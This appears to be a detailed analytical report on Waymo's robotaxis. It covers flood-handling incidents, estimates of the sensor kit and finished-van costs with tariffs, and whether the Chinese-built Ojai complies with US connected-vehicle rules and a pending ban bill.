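NHTSA said the cars could "slow and then drive into" the water, which suggests that the software responded wrongly to what the sensors detected. If the cars slowed because of the water, the sensors had worked at least partly.

But the car may have slowed only because it was raining hard, as Waymo's cars generally do, without detecting the water at all. Or it may have detected the water but mistaken a deep flood for a puddle. The software may even have weighed the water against the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road. NHTSA's letter does not establish which of these happened.

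The software's judgement still seems more important than the sensors. No current sensor can reliably measure the depth of muddy water from a moving car, so the software has to respond safely when the depth is uncertain. On most roads, that means stopping well short of the water or taking another route. The recall also covers both generations, despite their different cameras and lidars, which suggests that the problem lies in shared software or in a limit that better sensors had not removed.

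Waymo's temporary change kept cars away from places and weather where they might meet a flood, so it did not depend on the cars getting better at sensing or judging. This works only if Waymo knows in time where the floods will be. On 20 May, a month after the change reached the whole fleet, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour, as Quartz (2026) reported. Waymo pointed to how fast the rain had fallen. It paused service in Atlanta, and also in Dallas and Houston, where forecasters expected severe weather.

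Six months later, a Waymo in San Francisco made the opposite mistake. On 18 November, water coming out of manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that the car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams in the same storm. The Machine Record's incident register entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), lists another that was disabled at a junction in the south-east of the city.

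If Waymo makes its cars more cautious about water, they will block more roads that are safe to use, but if it makes them less cautious, more of them will drive into floods. Only a better estimate of the water's depth, or a remote worker who can quickly help the car find a way round, reduces both mistakes.

Waymo had tracked the November storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not suspend its Bay Area service until about 11 a.m. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), which carries an ABC News report, says Waymo stopped the service again five days later, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* reports that Waymo had also paused in the Bay Area on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning.

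The November 23 decision closely fits the test Waymo had described for winter, since San Francisco's officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. The November 18 storm was harder to judge because many people were still on the roads. Denver is likely to have many more days like that, with enough snow to make driving difficult but not enough to keep people at home.

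## What cheaper means: the sensor kit, the finished car and the ride

Waymo claims that the sixth-generation Driver costs less but gives no price. Reporters have given their own prices, often without separating the Driver's hardware from the car. The hardware kit consists of the sensors, the computer and the wiring between them. The base vehicle is the van as it leaves Zeekr's factory in Ningbo, priced before duty. The cost of the finished car covers the base vehicle, the kit, the duty and the installation. The cost per mile of service includes the cost of the finished car, spread over its working life, and everything Waymo spends on running it.

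The sensor kit has probably become much cheaper since 2020, but American tariffs have more than doubled the price of the van that carries it.

### The $20,000 kit

The most widely quoted price for the kit is "under $20,000". It seems to have first appeared in December 2025, in Electrek's *Waymo shuts down ‘can’t scale’ argument with quick test to fully autonomous*. The article gives it as an expected price and names no source.

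In February Electrek cited its own December article and called the number a "target", while newmobility.news presented it as a price Waymo said it had already reached. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* again called it a target in May, but in August Electrek wrote that Waymo "has said the hardware now runs under $20,000 per vehicle".

Waymo's February post does not say this, and in August 2024 Waymo promised a "significantly reduced cost". Unless Waymo gave a reporter the number privately, $20,000 is an unsourced target, and there is no good evidence that Waymo has reached it.

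The size of the saving is just as uncertain. In February, Electrek reported that the new kit cost more than 50% less than the fifth generation's. But in December it had attributed the same cut to the fifth generation itself, which matches Waymo's (2020) statement that the fifth-generation sensors came "at half the cost of our previous generation". Electrek may therefore have mistakenly applied an old claim to the new kit.

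A $20,000 kit is at least plausible. *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, a post in the Substack newsletter itcanthink, allowed $10,000 for the sensors and $14,000 for the computer. The author admitted that the sensor figure was "basically made up" and took the computer figure from the price of a workstation with two powerful Nvidia graphics cards. The author expected Waymo to pay less because it can use Google's chips.

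Other estimates are higher. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) gives about $25,000, a "rough estimate" that excludes installation. Morgan Stanley put the sixth-generation equipment at about $85,000, according to Molla's *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*.

Part of that gap may exist because the estimates count different things. Parts for one more van could cost $20,000 while the average cost per van is far higher, because Waymo also has to recover what it spent on design. If a custom chip cost $100 million to develop, it would add $20,000 to each of 5,000 vans but only $2,000 to each of 50,000. Morgan Stanley may have included some design costs, or the labour of installation, but Molla doesn't give the bank's method.

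### Where Waymo says the savings came from

Waymo's first explanation for the lower cost is that it buys 13 cameras instead of 29. It says its new camera gives much higher resolution than a conventional automotive one "at cost parity", so the saving comes from needing fewer of them. itcanthink puts ordinary car cameras at hundreds of dollars each or less. At $500 each, using 16 fewer cameras would save $8,000, plus the work of mounting and calibrating them. That is a large saving on a $20,000 kit, but it would explain less than a quarter of the $35,000 to $45,000 gap between Morgan Stanley's estimates for the two generations.

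Lidar probably accounts for more. Waymo credits five years of falling prices across the industry, and itcanthink estimates that a good unit might now cost $1,000 or less. Waymo designs its own lidars and builds their core components in California, so it presumably benefits from cheaper lasers and detectors rather than cheaper finished units. Radar chips have also become cheaper.

When Waymo's own chips replace a component, they can also remove the need for a housing, some cables and some cooling. But the chips save money only if Waymo builds enough vehicles to cover the cost of designing them.

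Preparing the base vehicle at the carmaker's factory spares Waymo from taking a consumer car apart to install wiring and mounts, though it doesn't make the sensors cheaper. Having fewer sensors also helps. Molla reports that Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli said it would "reduce complexity in the manufacturing process".

These savings are all in the Driver and its installation. When Waymo presented the system in 2024, Highways News' *Latest Waymo robotaxi to have fewer sensors to save costs* noted that the savings did not account for the new tariffs then facing Chinese electric vehicles.

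### What the tariff adds

Two estimates of the van's price after duty have circulated since the summer, and they differ by nearly $11,000.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price before duty | $38,500 | $39,000 |
| Duty rate | 102.5% | 127.5% |
| Duty | $39,500 | $49,700 |
| Price after duty | $78,000 | $88,700 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the rate. Axios credits the lower estimate to TechTimes, and newmobility.news credits the higher one to Forbes. AutoTechInsight cites Forbes for the imports but gives the lower rate.

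The higher rate is almost certainly right. The United States charges a standard 2.5% on imported cars and, since 27 September 2024, a further 100% on Chinese electric ones. Henry's *Zeekr looks to the US for easy money* gave the combined rate of 102.5% before the 100% duty took effect. In 2025 the government added another 25% on imported passenger vehicles. Wove's *Renault Zoe ZE50 from China*, a page from a private tariff calculator, quotes the official headings for both large duties and gives a total of 127.5%. The Ojai's minivan shape does not exempt it, since the wording quoted in Wove's *Hyundai Ioniq 6 N from China* names minivans. Waymo would pay less only if it had a special exemption, and it has not announced one.

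The price before duty is less certain. newmobility.news calls $39,000 "hypothetical", and the figure may be the Chinese showroom price of a similar family van, which would have comforts that Waymo does not need. American import declarations are better evidence, and Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* reports that they put the van's value at around $38,000.

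The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* puts the van's taxable value much lower, at $10,000 to $20,000, on the grounds that Waymo imports stripped-down vehicles. That range is hard to reconcile with the declarations or with the article's own price of $38,000 for the van. American customs normally values goods at the price the importer pays, so Waymo could hardly buy a van for $38,000 and declare half that.

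At a pre-duty price of $38,000 and a duty rate of 127.5%, Waymo pays about $48,500 in duty on each van, more than twice the target price of the kit. When Waymo and Geely announced the project in 2021, the rate was 27.5%, and the same van would have cost about $48,500 including duty, compared with about $86,500 now.

### The finished Ojai and the Jaguar

The cost of the finished car is the cost of the van plus the cost of the sensor kit. The table's totals for Axios and Carscoops are the sums of the parts each outlet reports.

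| Estimate | Base vehicle | Duty | Kit and installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| itcanthink | $40,000 | Not included | $34,000 | About $75,000 |
| Axios | $38,000 | $40,000 | $20,000, kit only | $98,000 |
| Carscoops | $38,000 | $48,500 | $25,000, kit only | $111,500 |
| Morgan Stanley | $38,000 | Not shown separately | $85,000 | About $125,000 |

The lowest total is the least reliable. itcanthink presented it as a guess and warned that tariffs might raise it a lot. In March 2026 an investment commentator's post, Gary Black Tracker (2026), repeated itcanthink's breakdown as the estimated cost of an Ojai "delivered", but did not mention tariffs or that the sensor price was invented.

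Adding 127.5% duty on the $40,000 van would raise itcanthink's guess to $125,000, the same as Morgan Stanley's total. The match is probably a coincidence, because Molla describes the bank's $85,000 as the cost of the driverless equipment, not of duty. If the bank left out duty, adding it should bring the bank's total to more than $170,000.

A reasonable estimate for the finished car is about $120,000. That includes $86,500 for the van after duty, $20,000 to $25,000 for the kit, and $10,000 for installation, which is itcanthink's guess. The total could easily be wrong by $20,000 either way.

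Estimates for the finished Jaguar are even rougher. Morgan Stanley estimates $75,000 for the car and $120,000 to $130,000 for the equipment, or about $200,000 in total. itcanthink says people believe the total is about $150,000. *Learn With Me*, a page from the investment firm Social Capital, puts a Waymo with 40 sensors at $75,000 to $120,000, but the low end would barely pay for the Jaguar without any sensors. Gary Black Tracker gives $150,000 to more than $200,000, although its own figures for the parts add up to at least $175,000. None of these estimates is based on an invoice or a figure from Waymo.

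A $120,000 Ojai is 40% cheaper than the Jaguar if the Jaguar cost $200,000, 20% cheaper if it cost $150,000, and no cheaper if it cost $120,000. Electrek predicted in August that the Ojai would cost less than half as much as the Jaguar. That is true only if the highest Jaguar estimate is right and the Ojai costs less than $100,000, which is unlikely under the correct duty.

After duty, the Chinese van costs Waymo about $11,500 more than Morgan Stanley's price for the Jaguar. Any saving on the finished car therefore has to come from the kit and its installation, although Electrek also suggested that the van's low price explains the saving.

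The Ioniq 5 could lower the cost of each robotaxi more than another round of cheaper sensors would. Molla gives its price as $35,000, and Hyundai builds it in Georgia, so Waymo would not pay import duty on the finished car. Even if Hyundai charged $15,000 extra for backup steering, backup brakes and powered doors, the base vehicle would cost about $36,000 less than the Ojai's, which is more than the whole kit is supposed to cost.

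### From the car to the mile

If a robotaxi lasts 300,000 miles, a $20,000 sensor kit costs about 7 cents a mile, and the Ojai, at Axios's estimate of $98,000, costs about 33 cents a mile. The cost per mile depends as much on how long the car lasts as on its price.

| Purchase | 200,000 miles | 300,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit at $20,000 | 10 cents | 7 cents | 4 cents |
| Ojai at $98,000 | 49 cents | 33 cents | 20 cents |
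| Ojai at $120,000 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 24 cents |
| Jaguar at $200,000 | 100 cents | 67 cents | 40 cents |

A $200,000 Jaguar that lasted 500,000 miles would cost as much per mile as a $120,000 Ojai that lasted 300,000. Nobody outside Waymo knows how long either car will last. An Ojai driven 150 miles a day would take about five and a half years to reach 300,000 miles, and none has carried the public for a full year.

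Interest adds to the cost. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo arranged $5 billion of debt in September to pay for expansion. If Waymo borrowed the $98,000 at 8% and paid it off steadily over five and a half years, interest would come to about $21,600, or another 7 cents a mile, which is as much as the kit costs.

Empty driving raises the cost further, because Waymo collects fares only for miles with a rider. Its cars in California had riders for 52.1% of their miles in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 33 cents for every mile driven becomes 63 cents for every mile with a rider, and the kit's 7 cents becomes 13.

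The van looks more affordable as a cost per ride. At 21 rides a day, roughly the fleet's average in early 2026, a $120,000 Ojai would give about 42,000 rides in five and a half years. That is about $2.90 a ride, including 48 cents for the sensor kit. The Next Web puts Waymo's revenue at $350 million a year, or about $13.50 a ride at 500,000 rides a week. That estimate may well be out of date, but even if revenue is higher, the kit would take only a few per cent of it.

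### Costs that a cheaper kit leaves alone

Several other expenses are each about as large as the kit. *Robotaxi Economics*, an older model of the business, estimates that maintenance of an ordinary car costs about 6 cents a mile, including a cent for tyres, and predicts that electric cars will need less maintenance. If an Ojai uses a third of a kilowatt-hour per mile and Waymo pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 7 cents a mile. If a worker paid $30 an hour spends 20 minutes a day cleaning the van and plugging it in, that adds $10 a day, or another 7 cents a mile.

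Waymo also has to rent depots, install chargers and pay the remote team that helps stuck cars. In California, cars stop and need that help about four times per hundred rides. If the sixth-generation Driver gets stuck as often as the fifth, cheaper cameras will not reduce the number of remote staff Waymo needs. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* reports that Waymo contracts some of the depot work, including charging and maintenance, to Moove, but Waymo still has to pay for that work.

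The cost of insurance depends mainly on crashes. *Robotaxi Economics* assumes that a large fleet insures itself, so its insurance cost is what it expects to pay for collisions. Cheaper sensors reduce the cost of repairing a bumper that contains a lidar, but not the compensation for an injured pedestrian.

The Ojai itself may reduce some of these costs. Electrek's May article lists an interior that is easier to clean, faster charging and modular parts for quicker repairs. Most of these are features of the van, so Waymo would not automatically get them by putting the same kit on an Ioniq 5.

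Sacra estimates Waymo's total cost at about $1.40 a mile. If 67 cents of that is for a $200,000 Jaguar, replacing it with a $120,000 Ojai would lower the total to about $1.13. A 40% cheaper car would therefore cut the cost per mile by only 19%. If the Jaguar cost less than $200,000, the saving would be smaller.

### Alphabet's losses

Alphabet reports Waymo's profits or losses only as part of Other Bets, a division that also contains its smaller experimental businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its revenue had been $344 million a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). The division's revenue is a poor guide to Waymo's because it grew by only 8% while Waymo's service was expanding much faster.

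The Other Bets loss does not prove that Waymo loses money on each ride, because much of it probably comes from research and opening new cities, and some comes from the other businesses. But if each of 5,000 Ojais cost $80,000 less than a Jaguar, Waymo would save $400 million over several years of buying vans, a fifth of what Other Bets lost in three months.

Waymo can reduce its loss per ride by giving more rides, because the cost of developing the Driver does not rise with each trip. The cheaper kit matters mainly because it lets Waymo buy more cars for those rides with the money it has raised, provided it can get them onto the road.

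### Mesa and the vans waiting there

Vehicles arrive nearly complete at the Mesa factory that Waymo runs with Magna, where workers add the Driver. The factory's target capacity is tens of thousands of vehicles a year, but actual output has been far lower.

By early August 2026 Zeekr had sent more than 3,200 vans, and about 300 of them were carrying riders. Electrek reported nearly 1,000 at the Arizona factory that month, hundreds of them already converted, while CleanTechnica reported about 500 there. On either count, well over half of the vans were neither at the factory nor carrying riders, and were presumably in storage or in testing. If 1,900 were waiting to enter the factory, Waymo had about $164 million tied up in them, including duty.

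The estimate of 5,000 imports by the end of the year looks realistic. Zeekr had sent about 350 vans a month so far in 2026 and would need to send about 390 a month to reach the total.

The number of Ojais in service has grown more slowly. Waymo's November recall covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Electrek had counted about 3,700 Jaguars in August, which would leave roughly 800 Ojais. By that estimate, Waymo had added about 500 since early August, or perhaps 150 a month. A factory working at that rate would produce 1,800 vehicles a year.

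The factory may not be the only bottleneck, because Waymo also needs depots, chargers and remote staff for each group of new cars. Until 19 August, it could not earn anything from an Ojai.

Stumpf, citing Semafor, reports that in October Waymo aimed to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first target looks out of reach based on the November count, since Waymo would have had to add about 3,500 vehicles in the last weeks of the year. To meet the second, it would have to add nearly 1,200 a month, about eight times its recent rate.

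Waymo would also need more vehicles than it has imported. All 5,000 Zeekrs and 3,700 Jaguars would make a fleet of 8,700, even if none wore out. Hyundai could supply the rest, since newmobility.news reports a possible order for up to 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028. Zeekr could too, if American law continues to allow imports of its vans.

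## Whether the Ojai counts as a Chinese car under US law

US customs treats the Ojai as a Chinese car and charges Waymo the duty on Chinese electric vehicles. The law on connected vehicles is more complicated, because whether a car counts as Chinese can depend on where it is built, who owns the maker, or who supplies and controls the software and radios.

The Ojai's body, battery and motor come from Zeekr's factory in Ningbo, so the van is Chinese by place of manufacture, although Geely's engineers developed it in Sweden. Ownership is mixed, since Zeekr's owner is Chinese but Waymo, which turns the van into a robotaxi, is American. Waymo says it supplies the software and radios itself, which would make the Ojai American by that measure.

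The federal rule now in force is based on ownership, software and radios. A bill that the House of Representatives may vote on in the week of 7 December 2026 would add the place of manufacture. The Ojai probably complies with the rule, but new imports would almost certainly be illegal under the bill.

### What the connected-vehicle rule bans

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the connected-vehicle rule, published it on 16 January 2025 as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The current wording is in *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule applies to road vehicles that can communicate wirelessly and weigh up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded.

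The rule bans imports of Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware, and imports or sales of finished vehicles that contain Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving. It also bans carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling connected vehicles in the United States, wherever the parts come from, and from running a commercial service there with self-driving cars. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, these carmakers include companies based elsewhere that Chinese companies own and control.

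Connectivity hardware means programmable parts that help a car send or receive radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as mobile-phone modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, and external antennas. The definition excludes equipment used only for sensing, such as lidar and radar, or only for receiving signals, such as GPS receivers. The ban on automated-driving technology covers only software, so a Chinese lidar on an American robotaxi would be legal.

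The software ban does not cover firmware (code written for one device mainly to control that device) or open-source software, unless someone has modified the open-source software and kept the modified version private. Software components finished before 17 March 2026 are also exempt, unless a Chinese-controlled company maintains or changes them after that date.

A supplier counts as Chinese if it is headquartered or incorporated in China, or if Chinese owners can control its important decisions through votes, board seats or contracts. Having a Chinese engineer on staff would not make Waymo's software Chinese.

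The software ban and the ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers both start with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year, which is why some summaries give 2029 and others 2030. Repair parts for cars from before model year 2030 stay legal.

A vehicle's model year can differ from the calendar year. Federal recall records list the first Ojais as model year 2025, so the software ban does not apply to those vans, regardless of who wrote their code.

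### Testing Waymo's argument

Waymo says that Zeekr delivers the base vehicle for the later vans without connectivity, and that Waymo then installs its own American driving system and communications equipment in Arizona. Waymo argues that nobody has broken the rule, because the finished robotaxi contains no Chinese technology of the kinds the rule covers.

If Waymo imports the van without networked radio equipment, the van is not a "connected vehicle" under the rule. It is also not a "completed" one, because the rule counts installing an automated driving system as part of manufacturing. The software ban applies only to completed vehicles, so the relevant software is whatever the van contains when Waymo completes it in Mesa.

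Outsiders cannot verify Waymo's claim that the van has no connectivity, but a few leftover radios would not necessarily violate the rule. Many tyre-pressure monitors, for example, use wireless sensors that typically transmit at 315 or 433 megahertz, below the rule's frequency threshold. Even a Chinese modem would not breach the hardware ban before model year 2030, but the software running on it could be illegal from model year 2027.

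The rule applies regardless of where a part was installed, so the second step matters less than it seems to. A Chinese modem that Waymo fitted in Arizona would still count as Chinese, while a Korean or Taiwanese one would be allowed. From model year 2030, Waymo will need to know who designed and made each radio component it buys.

The weakest point in the argument is Zeekr's software. The Ojai has code for its brakes, steering, battery, airbags and doors, and Waymo doesn't claim to have rewritten all of it. Most of this code is probably outside the rule because it doesn't connect the van to a network or drive it. But the Driver can't stop the van unless the brake controller carries out its commands, so a strict official might decide that the controller's code "directly enables" automated driving. Waymo's best answer would be that code written to operate the brakes is firmware.

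Servicing raises a similar problem. Zeekr remains responsible for defects in the van, and fixing a software bug like the one that disabled an airbag in 2025 normally means installing new code from the carmaker. The rule is unlikely to cover updates to an airbag sensor. But if Zeekr updated software that the rule does cover, the exemption for components finished before March 2026 would no longer apply to that software.

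The main bans cover companies that make or import connected vehicles "for sale", so Waymo could also argue that they do not apply to it because it keeps its vans and sells rides. But the rule defines a sale to include distributing a vehicle for "other commercial operations" for a price, which might be broad enough to include a robotaxi fleet. The separate ban on self-driving services by Chinese-controlled carmakers supports both readings. It shows that the department was thinking about robotaxis, but it would hardly be needed if every robotaxi ride already counted as a sale.

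Waymo's conclusion is probably right if the van is as Waymo describes it. Lauren Fix, a car commentator, asked the follow-up question, "who is checking?", when she set out the case against the Ojai in *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026).

The rule relies heavily on companies to check themselves. A manufacturer whose vehicles contain covered software must file a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. The manufacturer must certify that the software is not Chinese or Russian and that it has investigated its suppliers. Lying in a declaration is a federal offence, but the bureau can choose whether to verify what a company files.

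Waymo may not have to file even that for its own software. The rule covers software only if someone outside the United States has an interest in it, and requires no declaration if that interest is only a shareholding in an American company. Waymo could resolve much of the doubt by asking the bureau for an advisory opinion on the Ojai and publishing the reply.

### The Senate hearing and the new name

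Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican and former car dealer, questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February 2026, eight days before the Ojai announcement. Moreno argued that an American robotaxi company should not tie itself to a Chinese carmaker, because of the security risk and because it would make the United States more dependent on China. Peña replied that Zeekr supplied only the base vehicle, without connectivity, and that Waymo installed the driving system in the United States and kept control of the data.

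Peña gave a good answer on whether the van complies with the rule. That answer did not deal with Moreno's complaint about dependence, because removing a modem does not change who builds the van or who can stop supplying it. Moreno's bill, introduced 12 weeks later, would make the place of manufacture decisive.

The month before the hearing, Waymo had changed the van's name from Zeekr RT to Ojai, after a small town in southern California. The company said it did this because Americans did not know the Zeekr brand. Critics suspected that Waymo wanted to hide the van's Chinese origin.

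Both motives are plausible. Zeekr sells no cars to the American public, so its name means little to most riders. But "Ojai" isn't a familiar car name either, and Waymo has to tell people how to pronounce it. A Californian name also makes the van's Chinese origin less conspicuous at an awkward time. The change had no legal effect, and Zeekr still calls the van the RT in its filings with NHTSA.

### Volvo and Polestar

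Geely also controls the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars. Volvo builds some of its cars in South Carolina, but it needs permission to sell connected vehicles from model year 2027 onward because its owner is Chinese. Waymo is not Chinese-owned, so it can probably use a van built in Ningbo without permission.

Chinese-controlled companies cannot use the general authorisations that the bureau may issue for whole classes of transaction. Volvo would need a specific authorisation, which the bureau considers case by case. An applicant must show how it will limit the Chinese government's access to its technology, and the bureau considers the risk that someone could take data from the cars or control them remotely.

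Volvo reportedly received such an authorisation in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote on 1 July that the bureau had granted no individual exemptions. The firm could have missed one, because these decisions are confidential under the rule. Confirmation would probably have to come from Volvo.

Fix says Washington blocked Polestar, another brand linked to Geely, and asks why Waymo should be treated differently. The rule treats the two companies differently because Polestar sells connected cars under its own name, so its ownership counts against it, while Zeekr supplies an unfinished vehicle to an American company. That distinction does not necessarily make the Ojai safer, and Moreno's bill would remove it.

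### A bill about where the van was made

Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* on 29 April. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, both from Michigan, introduced a House version on 11 May. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026) describes the two bills as identical at that point.

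| | Commerce Department rule | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles made in China | No ban on that ground alone | 1 January 2027 |
| Carmakers with Chinese owners | Model year 2027, if the owners have control | 1 January 2027, if they own more than 15% |
| Chinese software | Model year 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year | 1 January 2030 |

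The bill as introduced would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles that come from China or were designed there. It would apply even if the connectivity had been removed before import or was going to be installed afterwards. That wording closely matches Waymo's arrangement with Zeekr. A vehicle designed to communicate would also count as connected, whether or not it could do so on arrival.

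A vehicle would count as Chinese if its factory was in China or if the Chinese government had jurisdiction over the company that made or supplied it. Both are true of the Ojai, so its Swedish engineering would not exempt it. Its new name would not exempt it either, since another clause covers products that someone has renamed or rebranded to get round the ban.

The minimum civil penalty would be the greater of $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction. Five times the $38,000 Waymo pays Zeekr for a van is only $190,000, so Waymo would face the $1.5 million minimum for each illegal import. If a violation continued for more than a day, each day would count as a separate violation.

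The text exempts vehicles that an American company imports solely for testing and evaluation. Waymo could presumably use this exemption to import a few Ojais for engineers to study, but not to run a public service. Employee rides might be allowed if their only purpose was testing.

The Commerce Secretary could authorise other imports, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the vehicle posed no undue risk of data theft or remote control, and no risk to critical infrastructure or to America's industrial base. Congress would then have 60 days to block the decision. Even if Waymo proved that the van was secure, it might fail the industrial test, because buying vans from Zeekr does nothing to help American carmaking.

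Existing authorisations under the Commerce Department's rule would generally last until 2032, which could protect Volvo if it has one. Waymo has maintained that the Ojai needs no permission, so it may have no authorisation to keep. It could argue that vans from before model year 2027 should stay exempt under another clause, which preserves exceptions under the existing rule. But it isn't clear that an exemption from the software ban would protect a van from a new ban on Chinese-built vehicles.

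### The bill in December 2026

The bill has since changed. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances 7 Bills, 6 Nominations*. When the committee voted in July, its chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial changes before it could become law, according to Li (2026) in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*.

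The original 15% limit would have covered Mercedes-Benz cars, because Chinese investors own about 20% of the company. On 20 November, Moreno said that negotiators had agreed on changes to protect it, as Political Wire's *Chinese Automakers Face Possible U.S. Ban* (2026) reported, quoting Bloomberg.

The four sponsors announced a deal between the House and the Senate in early December, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill as of 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026).

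According to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), the latest House text would bar "covered entities" from making, importing or selling vehicles primarily designed or manufactured in China, or by a "foreign entity of concern". The ban would start on 1 January 2027 and expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Secretary certified that national security still required it.

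The word "primarily" might give Waymo an argument that the original text did not. Before duty, Zeekr's van accounts for a little over half the likely cost of the finished robotaxi, or less than a third if Morgan Stanley's estimate for the equipment is right. But this argument would help only with the finished vehicle. Waymo imports the base van, which Zeekr makes almost entirely in China, and Zeekr itself would probably count as a foreign entity of concern.

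The House plans to use a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that many people expect the bill to reach that majority. The Senate would still have to pass the bill, and President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States, would have to sign it. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

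### Is a disconnected van a security risk?

The sponsors argue that connected cars collect a great deal of information about where people go and what is around them, and that someone could control the cars remotely. Moolenaar calls Chinese-made vehicles "rolling data collection devices".

Spying is a much weaker argument against the Ojai than against an ordinary Chinese car. Waymo's own equipment collects the most sensitive data, such as camera images, sound recordings and trip records. Zeekr's electronics handle things like wheel speed and battery temperature. To send any of this data to China, Zeekr's electronics would have to get it through Waymo's computer and modem or use a hidden radio. Waymo can restrict access to its computer and modem, and it can search for hidden radios by taking vans apart and monitoring their radio signals.

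Sabotage is harder to rule out because it does not require a radio. Someone could write brake or battery software that worked normally for 50,000 miles and then failed, and testing might not reveal it. The backup brakes would be less reassuring than usual, since they come in the same van. There is no public evidence that Zeekr has done this, and discovery would destroy Geely's business abroad. Still, Waymo's argument about connectivity does not address this risk. Inspecting the code or replacing the most important controllers would help.

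The sponsors also make an economic argument, which better cybersecurity would not address. According to the bill's findings, China exports nearly eight million vehicles a year, about twice as many as any other country. Dingell argues that subsidies and forced labour let Chinese companies undercut American ones. However, a few thousand robotaxis are a small part of the American car market, and none of them is for sale to the public.

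The main objections in the Senate have been to the bill's scope. Li reports fears that it could cover European carmakers and raise costs for American electric vehicle makers. According to EconoTimes, the Congressional Budget Office could not determine the bill's cost to businesses.

The bill would also treat a van without a modem as harshly as one that sends its data to China. That makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese carmakers out of the market, but it is a crude security measure because it gives nobody a reason to make a Chinese vehicle more secure. A narrower law could require independent inspection of the van's electronics and software. This would take more work to enforce, and the inspectors might miss something.

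### What Waymo could do

Waymo's simplest response would be to import as many Ojais as it can before 1 January 2027. It already has far more of the vans in the United States than it has put into service, and the threat of a ban gives it a reason to keep buying. The stockpile could also be the result of slow work in Mesa, so it does not prove that Waymo has been preparing for a ban.

Vans already carrying passengers are probably the least at risk from the bans, which mainly cover making, importing and selling vehicles, not driving them. But the original bill would let the Commerce Secretary prohibit particular uses of a Chinese vehicle, and it defines a transaction to include repairs and software updates. If the final law keeps that power, the Secretary could make it very hard for Waymo to keep the vans running.

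The legal status of unfinished vans is less certain. The original text would ban the "manufacture" of a Chinese vehicle as well as its import, and installing the Driver might count as manufacture. No clause expressly protects vans that arrived before the deadline but were still waiting in Arizona to be finished. Waymo would therefore want to finish as many as possible by the end of December, or get Congress to add such a clause.

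Waymo could also apply for an authorisation or ask the Commerce Department for a binding ruling, which the original bill would require within 45 days. Even if the Secretary granted an authorisation on 1 January, it could not take effect until early March.

Moving production to a Geely factory outside China would probably not be enough, because Geely would still own the maker. Waymo might license the design instead and have an American or Canadian company build the van. That would avoid the ownership problem, but it would take years, and the origin of the parts could still be an issue. The original bill would start to restrict Chinese battery electronics, airbags and seat belts in 2030, although the department would have until 2032 to apply some of those restrictions.

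The Georgia-built Ioniq 5 is a more practical replacement, but Waymo does not expect to carry public riders in it until 2027. If the bill becomes law with its current start date, Waymo will at first be able to expand only with the Ojais it has already imported, provided it can still legally finish them.

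## What the safety record says about a new generation

Waymo's best evidence that its cars are safe comes mostly from the fifth generation. On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Jaguars drove nearly all of those miles. The Ojai has new sensors, a new computer and a different body, so the record is evidence of its safety only to the extent that safety depends on what the two generations share.

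### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The analysis covers five metropolitan areas.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
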